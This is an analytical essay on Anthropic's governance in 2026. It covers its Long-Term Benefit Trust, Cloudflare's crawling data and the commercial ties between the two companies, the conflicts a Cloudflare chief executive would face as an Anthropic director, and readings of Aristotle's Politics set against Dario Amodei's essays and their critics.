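Defenders of the company also say that critics confuse influence with control. The Amodeis may have influenced the trustees, but only the trustees could cast the Class T vote, and nobody could take that vote away without their approval. The certificate partly supports this, since loops found no way in it for other stockholders to override the Trust, and converting the Trust's special stock into ordinary shares requires its consent. But the lawyers who drafted the arrangement said plainly that a supermajority could change the Trust against the trustees' wishes. The natural explanation, which loops suggests, is that the override is in the unpublished trust agreement. The Trust also seems to be party to a voting agreement, which might restrict whom the trustees can appoint or might be routine.

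Critics complained about how the trustees used the powers they clearly had. The trustees left a board seat empty for months after July 2024. They mostly chose directors who had run large companies, and by then Christiano and Matheny, whom Stein-Perlman regarded as the Trust's two AI safety experts, had both left. Defenders replied that the trustees had no deadline and that a few months is not long to find the right director. That seems a fair answer about the delay. The complaint about expertise is harder to dismiss, although Cuéllar had co-led a California working group on advanced AI models before he became a trustee. A director who has run Netflix or Novartis knows a great deal about overseeing executives, but may have to rely on those executives to explain why a model is or isn't dangerous.

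To help with this, Anthropic promised to give the trustees safety information directly. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for testing and protecting more capable models, a designated officer would report to the board and the Trust each quarter on whether Anthropic was complying. Defenders add that the trustees see reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before the company releases it. These defenders see the Trust as a backstop that should rarely need to act visibly.

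A backstop is hard to judge until it is tested. Some readers of Stein-Perlman's post doubted that investors would have put in billions if the board could stop the company for a year. Others answered that investors often accept some chance of losing everything, and may have thought a long pause unlikely. Several people brought up OpenAI, whose board used its clear legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 but had to take him back within days when most of the staff threatened to leave. As far as the public knew in May 2026, Anthropic's trustees and the directors they chose had not tried anything comparable.

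## Cloudflare's dealings with Anthropic and the conflicts a board seat would raise

By May 2026 Cloudflare was selling services to Anthropic, using one of Anthropic's models and launching a joint product with it. Cloudflare had also done more than any other company to publicize how many web pages Anthropic copied and how few readers it sent back. If Cloudflare's chief executive had joined Anthropic's board, he would have had an interest in both the companies' business with each other and the dispute over copying.

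### The dispute over crawling

AI companies collect much of their training text with crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically. Fortune (2024) reported that the repair company iFixit complained in July 2024 that Anthropic's crawler had hit its site nearly a million times in one day. Cloudflare began giving website owners tools against AI crawlers that summer.

Website owners had put up with search engine crawlers because search engines sent them readers, who looked at ads or bought subscriptions. A chatbot often answers the question itself, so fewer people click through. Prince recalled in Digiday's *The accidental guardian* that when publishers first complained to him about this, he put it down to the media's fear of new technology. He changed his mind when he looked at Cloudflare's data.

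Cloudflare measures the problem with a crawl-to-referral ratio, the number of pages a company's crawlers fetch for each visitor it sends back. In *The crawl before the fall… of referrals*, Belson and Rhea explain that they calculate Anthropic's ratio by dividing the number of web pages its crawlers request from sites behind Cloudflare by the number of page requests that come from links on Anthropic's own sites. For the week of 19 to 26 June 2025, Anthropic's ratio was 70,900 to 1, the highest on their list.

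Several later figures also come from Cloudflare's data. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025) gives monthly ratios from January to July 2025. SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026) gives one for January 2026, and Business Insider's *The most 'ethical' AI company might also be the web's biggest freeloader* (2026) gives one for early April. Prince quoted his own numbers to Axios in June 2025, as excerpted in Slashdot's *Publishers Facing Existential Threat From AI, Cloudflare CEO Says*, and later that year in Fortune (2025). He gave his figure for March 2026 in an interview at the South by Southwest festival, published as Masters of Scale's *The internet is breaking. So what’s next?*.

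| Period | Pages per visitor, Cloudflare's data | Pages per visitor, according to Prince |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Around January 2025 | 286,930 | 6,000 |
| June 2025 | 71,283 | 60,000 |
| July 2025 | 38,066 | |
| November 2025 | | 40,000 |
| January 2026 | 47,778 | |
| March 2026 | | about 130,000 (implied) |
| Early April 2026 | 8,800 | |

In June 2025, Prince was roughly right about how many pages Anthropic crawled per visitor it sent to websites, but wrong about the trend. He said the ratio had grown tenfold in six months, but Cloudflare's data show it had fallen by three quarters since January. In March 2026, he said getting traffic from Anthropic was 65,000 times harder than getting it from "the Google of old". He usually says the old Google crawled two pages per visitor, which would put Anthropic at about 130,000. That is far above what Cloudflare measured in January or April, though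 he may have had a different baseline in mind, and he added that things were changing.

Anthropic replied in September 2025 that it could not confirm Cloudflare's figures and that its new web search feature was sending rapidly growing numbers of visitors to websites, according to Çelebi (2025), in *Cloudflare tracks Anthropic’s Claude crawl-to-refer ratio*. The second point fits Cloudflare's numbers, which show the crawl-to-refer ratio falling by 87 percent between January and July. Claude's web search, which links to its sources, became available to paying American users in March 2025 and to everyone by May. Anthropic did not respond when Business Insider asked for comment in April 2026.

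Cloudflare also misses some of the visitors, because clicks in Claude's native app don't carry the label that shows a website where a reader came from. Belson and Rhea acknowledge that this may inflate the ratio by an unknown amount. If nine clicks in ten came from the app, 8,800 to 1 would become 880 to 1. The result also depends on which week Cloudflare picks and which websites are its customers, according to a critique in Search Engine Journal. Its author found seven different ratios for Anthropic, published within about 13 months and all attributed to Cloudflare, ranging from 70,900 down to 2,237.

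A company can also have a high ratio because it sends websites few visitors, even if it doesn't crawl a lot. In July 2025 Anthropic's main crawler made about 10 percent of the AI and search crawling requests in Cloudflare's sample, and OpenAI's crawlers made between 13 and 14 percent, but Anthropic's ratio was 35 times OpenAI's. OpenAI must therefore have been sending websites about fifty times as many visitors, presumably because far more people used ChatGPT. Training a good model takes a lot of text regardless of how many customers a company has, so a company with fewer users will look worse on this measure.

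Even so, the publishers had a point, because Google was fetching fewer than ten pages per visitor that month. Anthropic's ratio kept falling after Prince's post, to 484 to 1 by October 2026, according to SEOmator.

### Blocking crawlers and charging them

On 1 July 2025 Cloudflare started blocking AI crawlers on websites new to its network unless the owner allowed them. Prince told Stratechery that the company was blocking crawlers that gather training data but not those that look something up for a search. Anthropic could therefore still send Claude to read a page for a user and link to it.

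At the same time, Cloudflare introduced pay per crawl, which lets website owners charge crawlers a set price per page. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare can deliver it, refuse, or reply with the price. A crawler whose operator has signed up can then repeat the request and agree to pay. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it on to the owner. Owners can also quote a price to a crawler whose operator has no Cloudflare account. AdTech Explained's *Cloudflare vs. the AI Crawlers* points out that this blocks the crawler but shows the operator that a deal is possible.

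It is unclear how much AI companies have paid this way. In its *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), on 7 May, Cloudflare still described pay per crawl as under discussion with one large customer. The blocking tools do bring in revenue. In the *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), Prince said an American media company had signed a three-year, $3.1 million contract for them and some other services.

Cloudflare has customers on both sides of the fight between publishers and AI companies. That is a more accurate description than Prince's frequent claim, reported by Digiday, that it has "no dog in the fight". He told investors on the February call that Cloudflare was built to capture value on both sides when AI agents use websites.

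### The business between the two companies

The two companies were working together before the blocking began. On 1 May 2025, Cloudflare (2025) announced that Asana, PayPal and other software companies were using its developer platform to connect their products to Claude, so that Claude could carry out tasks in them for users.

Anthropic also depended on Cloudflare's network. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Cloudflare's November 2025 outage took Claude and ChatGPT offline for several hours. Prince said in March 2026 that all the big AI companies were customers. A month earlier he had told investors that "a leading AI company" had signed a two-year, $85 million contract, Cloudflare's largest ever by annual value. He didn't name the company, and no public record shows that it was Anthropic.

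By spring 2026 Cloudflare was using Anthropic's technology too. Anthropic had invited it through a program called Project Glasswing to try Mythos Preview, a model that drew attention for finding security flaws. Cloudflare said in *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 18 May, that it had used the model on more than fifty of its own code repositories. That required a fair amount of trust, since a flaw in Cloudflare's code could endanger every website that relies on it.

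The next day Cloudflare (2026) announced a partnership on Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for businesses that want Claude to carry out long tasks. Claude's step-by-step decisions run on Anthropic's platform. When the agent has to run code or reach a company's private data, it does so in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, on Cloudflare's network, which can keep a record of what the agent did. The announcement quoted Prince and called the partnership the latest milestone in an ongoing collaboration. His post about the board is also from May, but it isn't known whether the post or the announcement came first.

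### What a director would have owed each company

The rules below would have hindered any Cloudflare chief executive who wanted the seat, but Prince is not known to have declined because of them.

As a director of Anthropic, a Delaware corporation, Prince would have owed it a duty of loyalty under Delaware law, which would have required him to put its interests ahead of his own and those of any other company he served. He already owed Cloudflare the same kind of duty. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), a case about people who were directors of both a parent company and its subsidiary, the Delaware Supreme Court held that serving on two boards doesn't reduce the duty owed to either company.

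Directors can legally serve two companies that do business with each other, and many do. When the companies' interests differ, the director normally discloses the conflict, stays out of the discussion and doesn't vote. Delaware law doesn't strictly require the director to leave the room, but it protects a deal from most legal challenges if the directors without a conflict know the important facts and a majority of them approve it in good faith.

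Recusal doesn't help much with what a director already knows. As a director of Anthropic, Prince might have learned in March about a product that would compete with one of Cloudflare's in June. He wouldn't have been allowed to use that information at Cloudflare, but he would still have been making decisions about Cloudflare's products in April while knowing it.

Customers might have worried about this more than the courts would have. Prince told investors that the company behind the $85 million contract had picked Cloudflare partly for its "strategic neutrality". OpenAI might reasonably question that neutrality if Prince helped to govern Anthropic.

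Conflicts could also have arisen over matters other than crawling. Amazon and Google had invested billions in Anthropic, and both run large cloud businesses that compete with Cloudflare for some customers. Prince was also pressing British regulators to make Google separate its search crawler from its AI crawler. He could probably have voted on some of Anthropic's dealings with the two companies, but Anthropic's lawyers would have had to check each one.

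### Whether Prince would have counted as independent

American stock exchanges require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Anthropic was still private in May 2026, so the requirement didn't yet apply, but a company that might soon go public had good reason to consider it when choosing directors.

Under New York Stock Exchange rules, an executive of another company can't count as an independent director if payments between the two companies, in either direction, exceeded a limit in any of the last three financial years. The limit is $1 million or 2 percent of the other company's revenue, whichever is greater. Cloudflare's 2025 revenue was $2.17 billion, according to Converge Digest, so the limit for Prince would have been about $43 million.

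Nasdaq's limit is $200,000 or 5 percent of the recipient's revenue, whichever is greater. Anthropic could therefore have paid Cloudflare up to about $108 million in a year without Prince failing that test.

How much Anthropic paid Cloudflare isn't public. The unnamed AI company's contract averaged $42.5 million a year, just under the New York limit. It was Cloudflare's largest contract by annual value, so no single contract Anthropic signed before 2026 can have been worth more per year, although Anthropic could have had several contracts or spent more than it had committed to. Prince would probably have passed the payment tests on either exchange.

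Passing them wouldn't have been enough, because the board must also decide whether any other tie would compromise the director's judgment. Anthropic's directors would have had to consider the joint product and the crawling dispute as well as the payments. But a company can have some directors who aren't independent, so a finding that Prince wasn't independent would have kept him off certain committees but not off the board.

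With Prince on the board, an Anthropic IPO would also have made public some of the company's business with Cloudflare. In an S-1, a company must disclose transactions above $120,000 in which a director has a material interest. Because Prince runs Cloudflare and owns shares in it, the rule would probably have covered its contracts with Anthropic.

### Competitors and outside boards

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an American antitrust law, prohibits one person from being a director or officer of two competing companies. The government doesn't have to show wrongdoing or harm to consumers. Section 8 also covers private companies if each has capital and profits above a threshold of a little over $50 million, which both Cloudflare and Anthropic easily passed.

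It is much less certain that the two were competitors in the legal sense. They mostly sold different things, with some overlap. Cloudflare charges developers to run openly available AI models on its network, and some of those developers could use Claude instead. Both companies also sell environments for running code that AI agents write.

The law makes an exception if either company's competing sales are below 2 percent of its total sales. For Cloudflare that again comes to about $43 million, but it doesn't report revenue by product, so outsiders can't check whether its competing sales fall below that. It seems more likely than not that the exception would have covered Prince in May 2026.

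That might not have lasted, because technology companies tend to move into each other's markets. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, joined Apple's board in 2006, when the two companies had little reason to compete. He left three years later, after Google had released a phone operating system and announced one for computers. Steve Jobs said Schmidt would have had to recuse himself from more and more of the meetings. The Federal Trade Commission had also been looking into the arrangement.

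Proxy advisers, which advise large investors on how to vote at shareholder meetings, would have been the smallest obstacle. Because they worry that busy directors don't do the job properly, Institutional Shareholder Services recommends voting against a sitting chief executive who is on more than two other public companies' boards, and Glass Lewis objects to more than one. Anthropic wouldn't have counted while it was private, and after a listing it would have counted as one outside board, which both firms allow.

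### A vote on paying websites

Suppose Prince had joined the board, and management asked the directors to approve a plan to pay websites for the pages Anthropic crawls. The plan might follow a scheme he floated to Stratechery, in which each AI company would put $1 per monthly user per year into a fund for content creators. He estimated that this would raise about $10 billion a year across the industry. If Claude had 100 million monthly users, a figure used only for illustration, Anthropic would pay $100 million a year.

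Another option would be to pay per page. At a tenth of a cent a page and 8,800 pages per visitor, Anthropic would pay $8.80 for every visitor it sent to a website. In competing with OpenAI, Anthropic would probably do better under the per-user fund, because OpenAI crawled only somewhat more but had far more users. Cloudflare might prefer payment per page, since it already had a system for that. It could also earn money from the fund if it ran the payments, and a 5 percent fee on Anthropic's share alone would bring it $5 million a year. Prince hadn't proposed such a fee, but he told Stratechery that if Cloudflare added value, it would capture some of it.

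He would therefore have had to disclose Cloudflare's interest in the plan and stay out of the decision. He also had a smaller personal interest to disclose. He and his wife own the Park Record, a local newspaper in Utah, and he said in March 2026 that it might earn more that year from licensing stories to AI companies than from digital advertising.

The board would then lose his advice on a subject he probably knew better than any other director. In Masters of Scale's March interview, he said AI companies had told him they would pay for content as soon as Google did. In Masters of Scale's *Blocking AI crawlers to save the internet*, he described them as willing to pay if their competitors had to pay too. Anthropic's directors would want to know whether that was still true. But if Prince had learned a rival's plans as its supplier, it would have been wrong for him to pass them on.

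His absence could also have changed the result. If he had held one of the Trust's seats on a full board, his recusal would have left the same three-to-three split as Kreps's departure did, and Dario Amodei could have broken the tie. The other directors would still have had to consider publishers' interests, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation.

Afterwards, Prince would have faced the same conflict at Cloudflare. If Anthropic agreed to pay through Cloudflare's system, someone at Cloudflare would have had to negotiate the fee. He could have handed the negotiation to a colleague, but the colleague would still have worked for him.

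### The Clifford case

A conflict involving Anthropic became public in Britain four months after Prince's post. Matt Clifford, who wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. In September 2026 he joined Anthropic as managing director of international affairs, dealing with governments outside North America, and said he would stay on at ARIA.

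Matt Clifford announced that he was leaving ARIA five days after starting his new role, even though a government department had reviewed the overlap and approved safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*). Clifford said he didn't want the new role to distract from the agency's work, but the Guardian reported that pressure from senior members of parliament had forced him out. Parliament then wanted to see the conflict assessments.

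Clifford's position was harder to defend than Prince's would have been. Clifford was a senior Anthropic employee whose job was to deal with governments, while also chairing a government agency. Prince would have been a part-time director whose main job was at a private company, so he wouldn't have needed a minister's approval or had to answer to parliament. But Clifford had official clearance and still gave up the chair within a week. Similarly, even if Cloudflare's lawyers had cleared Prince, OpenAI could have moved its business elsewhere without showing that he had broken any rule.

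## What Aristotle's Politics argues and what the gift could mean

Prince said he had sent other copies of the book with a message about ethics and trust, which is the nearest thing to an explanation of the gift. If the Amodeis' copy came with the same message, he was recommending Aristotle as a guide to trustworthy government. Parts of the *Politics* suit that purpose well, but others, such as the defence of slavery and the argument for absolute monarchy, do not.

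According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Political Theory* (1998), Aristotle's father was physician to the king of Macedon, and Aristotle himself tutored the future Alexander the Great. He wrote or at least worked on the *Politics* in Athens between 335 and 323 BC. He lived there as a resident alien, so he wasn't a citizen by his own definition in book three, chapter one, which requires a share in judging cases and holding office.

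### Six kinds of government

Aristotle, in the *Politics*, sorts governments by how many people rule and whose benefit they rule for. This gives him six types in III.7:

| Who rules | For the common good | For the rulers' own good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person | Kingship | Tyranny |
| A few | Aristocracy | Oligarchy |
| Many | Polity | Democracy |

Aristotle classes democracy as a bad form of government because he means the poor majority ruling for its own benefit. Scholars call the good version "polity", and Benjamin Jowett's nineteenth-century translation calls it "constitutional government". In III.8 Aristotle adds that the number of rulers matters less than their wealth. A city where people rule because they are rich is an oligarchy, even if the rich outnumber the poor.

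Aristotle explains the difference between the columns in III.6. A doctor practises medicine for the patient's sake, while a master directs slaves mainly for his own. Aristotle thinks government over free people should be like the doctor's work, and that the natural way for equals to do this is to take turns in office, each looking after the others' interests as they had looked after his. He complains that officeholders in his own day clung to their posts for the money, as if they were invalids who stayed healthy only while in office.

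### Whether many people judge better than a few

In III.11 Aristotle sees some truth in the idea that the many should have supreme power instead of the few best. He says ordinary people may judge better together than a few excellent ones, just as a feast to which many contribute is better than a dinner that one person pays for. At a play, different spectators understand different parts, and together they understand the whole.

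The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this seems to anticipate the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose seven directors, the size of Anthropic's full board in April 2026, vote on a question with a right answer. If each has a 60 percent chance of being right and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right about 71 percent of the time. With 101 voters, it will be right about 98 percent of the time. But if each director has only a 40 percent chance, the majority of seven will be right just 29 percent of the time, and adding more people who are as badly informed will make the majority even less likely to be right.

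Board members who have all read the same briefing from management are unlikely to make unrelated mistakes. Aristotle's version of the argument depends less on unrelated mistakes, because it relies on people knowing different things and combining what they know. It therefore supports a varied board more than a large one.

Aristotle also doubts that the argument works for every crowd. He wouldn't let poor citizens hold the highest offices individually, because he expects them to be foolish or dishonest, but he thinks a city that shuts them out entirely will be full of enemies. His solution, which he credits to the Athenian lawgiver Solon, is to let the people as a body elect officials and call them to account.

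Aristotle then raises an objection that often comes up in arguments about regulating AI, that only experts can judge experts. On this view, only a doctor can judge another doctor's work, and only people who know geometry can choose a good geometer. He replies that educated amateurs can judge medicine too, and that a group may judge as well as the experts or better. He adds that the maker is not always the best judge of the product. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder does, and a guest judges a dinner better than the cook.

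That reply works for things people can judge by using them, such as whether Claude writes decent software. But a guest can't always taste poison, and a customer can't always tell whether a model might help somebody build a biological weapon. Customers need an expert to test the model, and some way to know whether to trust that expert.

### The person of outstanding virtue

In III.13 of the Politics, Aristotle makes an exception for anyone whose virtue and political ability are so far above everyone else's that comparison is pointless. He reasons that laws are for equals, so it would be ridiculous to make them for such a person, who would be like a god among men.

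Greek democracies used ostracism to banish overly powerful citizens for a time. Aristotle sees a kind of justice in this, comparing it to a painter's refusal to give a figure one oversized foot, however beautiful the foot. But banishing someone for being too good seems wrong to him, and he thinks treating that person as a subject would be like claiming authority over Zeus. He concludes that the only option left is for everyone to obey that person gladly and for life. He repeats this conclusion in III.17 and extends it to a whole family.

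It is hard to tell how seriously Aristotle meant this. He names no living person who qualifies and gives no procedure for finding one. Claimants could hardly vouch for themselves, because he says in III.9 that most people are bad judges in their own case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats absolute kingship as the limiting case of aristocracy: if the best people should rule, and one of them is incomparably the best, that person should rule alone. On this interpretation, the exception follows from his theory of merit, whether or not anyone ever meets the condition.

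### The best man or the best laws

In III.15 Aristotle asks whether the best man or the best laws should govern. The case for laws goes roughly like this:

1. Whoever governs has to rely on general principles, and law supplies them.
2. A ruler without passions is better than one who has them by nature.
3. Every human being has passions, and the law has none.
4. So law is a better ruler than even the best man.

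Supporters of kingship answer that general principles aren't enough, because no lawmaker can foresee every circumstance. They say it is absurd to go by written rules in any skilled work. Even in Egypt, a doctor was free to change a treatment after the fourth day, though he did so at his own risk before then. They argue that a good ruler can likewise judge each case as it arises.

Aristotle largely grants this. He suggests that the best man should make the laws, and that they should hold except where they miss the mark. But somebody has to decide the cases that the laws get wrong or don't cover. He asks whether that should be one excellent man or everybody, and leans towards everybody. He repeats the feast comparison and adds that a large quantity of water is harder to spoil than a small one. He also argues that one ruler may lose his temper, but a whole assembly is unlikely to do so at once.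 He has in mind free men who never break the law and only fill the gaps in it.

Aristotle's opponent points out that a group, unlike one man, can split into factions. Aristotle answers that the members of the group are as good as that man. This doesn't really deal with the problem, since good people also disagree.

Kingship has practical difficulties too. A king will want to leave his power to his children, who may be no better than anybody else. He also needs guards to enforce the law, and Aristotle thinks he should have enough to overpower a few people but not the whole city.

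III.16 contains a separate argument from equality. If citizens are equals, it is unjust for one of them always to rule the rest, so they should take turns. Any order of taking turns is already a law, so equality leads to the rule of law. The law can also train officials to use their judgment where it has gaps, and let people amend it when experience suggests something better.

The Politics then uses the example of the doctor to support the other side of the argument. Patients do better with a doctor than with a medical book because the doctor has no reason to treat them badly, while officials often act out of spite or favoritism. A patient who suspected that his enemies had bribed the doctor would prefer the book. Doctors who are ill call in other doctors because they don't trust their judgment about themselves.

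The best-known line in III.16 is that the law is "reason unaffected by desire". Aristotle reports much of that chapter as what others argue, though people quote the line as his own view. He opens III.17 by asking whether the argument might be true in some cases and not in others. He decides that it is true among people who are alike and equal, but that a person of outstanding virtue should still be king. He states his own view more plainly at the end of III.11, where he concludes that good laws should be supreme and that officials should decide only what the laws can't settle precisely.

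Aristotle had already identified the problem with this in III.10. Laws tend to favor whoever made them, and an oligarchy will pass oligarchic laws, so telling rulers to follow the rules settles little until we know who wrote them.

### Plato's guardians

The term "philosopher king" comes from the *Republic*, in which Aristotle's teacher Plato has Socrates describe an ideal city. Its rulers, the best of a class called guardians, are philosophers with a long, special education. They have no private property or families of their own, so they won't put these ahead of the city.

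Aristotle spends much of Book II criticizing this plan, mostly its shared property and families. He says that people take least care of what belongs to everybody, and he blames quarrels over property on human wickedness, which sharing won't fix. His main complaint in II.5 about who rules is that the same people always do. In Plato's story, a god put gold into some souls at birth and silver, brass or iron into others, so the others never get a turn to rule. Aristotle thinks this is dangerous because spirited men, warriors above all, won't put up with it. He also says that the guardians would be like a garrison occupying somebody else's city, and that if even they are unhappy, as Plato's plan seems to imply, it is hard to see who would be happy.

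None of this means that wisdom is a bad reason to give someone power. In II.2, Aristotle even says that it would be better for the same people to stay in office where possible, just as it is better for shoemakers to keep making shoes. He recommends taking turns because citizens are equals and it is fair for all of them to share in governing.

### Tools that work by themselves

Someone looking for artificial intelligence in the *Politics* would turn to I.4, where Aristotle imagines tools that work on their own, obeying or even anticipating people's wishes. He mentions the moving statues of Daedalus and the tripods of the god Hephaestus, which in Homer go to the gods' assembly by themselves. He writes that if shuttles could weave and picks could play the lyre without a hand to guide them, master craftsmen would not need servants and masters would not need slaves.

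The passage explains why a household needs slaves, though out of context it looks like a prediction of automation. Aristotle has just defined a slave as a living tool, and he mentions the self-moving shuttle as something that doesn't exist. He then says that a slave's job is mainly to help the master live, not to make things. In this respect a slave is like a bed or a coat, which is simply used, rather than a shuttle, which produces cloth. By that reasoning, an automatic loom might replace a weaver's assistant but not a household slave.

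Aristotle also makes a moral argument for slavery, which better tools wouldn't have answered. In I.5 he claims that some people are slaves by nature, because they can follow reasoning but can't do it for themselves, and that slavery is good for them. He concedes in I.6 that many actual slaves are prisoners of war, perhaps of an unjust war, and that the critics of slavery have a point about them. But by his argument, natural slaves would be better off with masters even if machines did all the work.

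The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Aristotle asserts the slaves' mental incapacity without evidence. It also says his arguments are so weak that some commentators take them as ironic, though it says this reading isn't necessary. Prince's known remarks about Aristotle are about trust and the rule of law, and there is no sign that he chose the Politics because of Book I, chapter 4.

### What Dario Amodei has written about companies like his

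Dario Amodei had taken a public position on some of these questions before Prince's post, in an essay published on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei lists those he fears might use AI to seize power, from most to least worrying. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres. AI companies are next, which he says is awkward for the head of one to admit. They have the computers, the best models and the expertise, and some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what a takeover would require would be illegal for them or at least very suspicious.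 But he thinks a company could, for example, use its products to brainwash its customers.

Amodei doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud, is adequate for governing AI companies. He suggests the companies could publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without accountability. He also raises the possibility that powerful AI will make autocracy so terrible that democracy becomes the only acceptable form of government.

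Amodei was more specific in June 2026, the month after Prince's post. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalls that companies such as the East India Company once grew powerful enough to capture a state or behave like one. He worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to governments or companies, and he wants checks on both. He would require testing of the most powerful models by qualified outsiders and let the government block a dangerous one, with safeguards against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. He offers Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as one example of a check inside a company and says the industry should look for ones that go further.

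Much of this would fit in III.16, with the outside testers in the role of the other doctors whom a sick doctor calls in. But in a footnote Amodei also makes the royalists' objection to general rules. He writes that a company that commits itself to a rigid list of safety requirements is likely to spend 95 percent of its compliance effort on ones that turn out to matter very little, and to find that the list left out some of the biggest risks. He says Anthropic has seen this happen with its own voluntary rules, which are at least easier to change than a law. Aristotle warns in II.8, though, that people obey laws largely out of habit and that frequent changes weaken the habit, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

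The people Amodei thanks for comments on drafts apparently include all three of the trustees at the time and one of the Trust's directors, Vas Narasimhan. Chief executives often consult such people, and their comments may well have improved the essay. But the people who might one day have to overrule him were also helping him make his case. Aristotle remarks in III.16 that kings pick their friends as colleagues, though he draws a slightly different conclusion, that a king who thinks his friends fit to share power has admitted that he has equals.

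Dario Amodei kept to this position through the autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He also warns there that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). His essays are little evidence of what his sister thinks.

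### The philosopher-king criticism

Critics have mostly not disputed that AI companies need watching. They object to Amodei's role in deciding how.

The New Republic responded to the June essay by arguing that Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, claim special knowledge. If they alone understand what their products can do, it seems nobody else could know how to regulate those products. The magazine warned readers not to mistake the two for "philosopher kings building a god" and described them as wealthy men who want to get wealthier. It compared their proposals to oil companies' climate plans, which the companies mostly walked back when governments didn't enforce the transition. It conceded that Amodei may believe his own warnings.

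The complaint about special knowledge is close to the claim Aristotle answers in III.11, that only doctors can judge doctors. It fits Amodei imperfectly, because he was asking for outside testing and for a government power to block his own models, which would be odd requests from someone who thought only he could judge them. But he drafted the proposal himself, and a large company can afford compliance costs that would put a small one out of business, so asking for regulation doesn't remove his financial interest.

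In September, after Amodei called for slowing down AI development, Karpf argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that people should take Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power. Karpf agreed that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a better objection because it would hold even if Amodei were completely sincere. Aristotle's case for law doesn't depend on rulers being bad either, since he argues in III.16 that passion distorts the judgment of even the best of them.

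Lovely (2026) went further in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, replying to Amodei that nobody had voted for what he was building and that nobody would if they had the chance. Axios had reported on 25 November that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Amodei had called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said he had always written that legitimate democratic processes must govern AI. Lovely also cited an old Anthropic slide, disclosed in litigation, that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

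A slide from several years ago is poor evidence of what Amodei believes now, and it may have been a joke. Lovely's point about voting is more serious, though it applies to most inventions, and democracies usually regulate a technology after it appears. Anyone who did want a superintelligent machine to rule could find some support in the *Politics*, which argues in III.13 and III.17 that a being incomparably better at governing should govern. They would still have to explain how people could tell such a being from one that was only very persuasive.

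### Why Prince might have sent it

The best-supported explanation is that the gift was advice to bind power by rules. This fits Prince's message about trust and the three conditions he described to Patel: transparency, consistency and accountability.

The *Politics* supports those three conditions unevenly. Accountability clearly appears in Solon's arrangement in III.11 and in the suggestion in III.16 that rulers should be only guardians and ministers of the law. Consistency does too, since the complaint against personal rule is that officials play favorites. Transparency is harder to find in Book III. The closest match is V.8, where Aristotle advises officials to hand over public money in front of the assembled citizens and to deposit copies of the accounts with various groups, but this concerns transparency about money more than about how officials reach decisions. Prince's list is not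 Aristotle's own, though it is a fair modern summary of some of what he thought.

The book also contains the main objection to Prince's advice, which is that rules can't cover every case. Prince had faced this problem with the Daily Stormer, 8chan and Kiwi Farms. Each time he decided, as the royalists in III.15 would have, that the case couldn't wait for a law. An AI company that discovered a danger no rule covered would be in the same position. Aristotle would let officials use their judgment there, but he would prefer that several decide together rather than one alone.

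A more exciting explanation, though one with less evidence, is that the gift was a warning against rule by the wise. That would fit the recipients, who run a company whose founders think they understand the dangers of AI unusually well. Book II is an early attack on Plato's guardians, and III.11 defends the judgment of ordinary people. But Prince is not known to have mentioned philosopher kings when discussing the book, and he sent it to the heads of AI companies generally, not just Anthropic's. The *Politics* would also be a strange choice for such a warning, because Aristotle thinks the best people have the strongest claim to rule and in one case wants everybody to obey them for life. Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, which attacks Plato at length, would have made the point with less risk of misunderstanding.

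Readers might also take the gift as a comment on how Anthropic is governed, since Prince mentioned it alongside the board approach. One problem with this reading is that Aristotle thought a city was quite unlike a business. In III.9 he says that if people had come together only for property, the oligarchs would be right to want power in proportion to it. Someone who put in one coin out of a hundred would then have no claim to the same share as the person who put in the other ninety-nine. Stockholders' votes are roughly proportional to their investment, so he would not have objected to how an ordinary company allocates them.

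As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic isn't quite an ordinary company. If Prince wanted to criticize how it is governed, he could have found material in the book. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust own no stock in the company, choose their own successors and look after the interests of people who have no say in appointing them. In those respects they resemble Plato's guardians more than anything Aristotle recommends, although they serve one-year terms and don't run the company. Under Solon's plan, the people AI affects would elect the trustees, or at least call them to account. But there is no evidence that Prince had any of this in mind, and he was already sending out the same book before the Trust's appointees had a majority on the board.

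The gift may just have been a courtesy. Prince gives the *Politics* to a lot of people, and a signed book is a friendly thing to send someone whose board one doesn't want to join. A message telling people that they have to think about ethics is a little more pointed, but advice can be polite. The book could only have softened the refusal if it arrived at the same time or later, and the Amodeis may already have had their copy when somebody asked Prince about the board.

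## Who came to control Anthropic's board, June to December 2026

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, six months after Prince's post. As part of the sale, it gave its seven co-founders a special share that carries just over half the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust kept the right to elect most of the directors. Together, the founders and the trustees can now choose the entire board.

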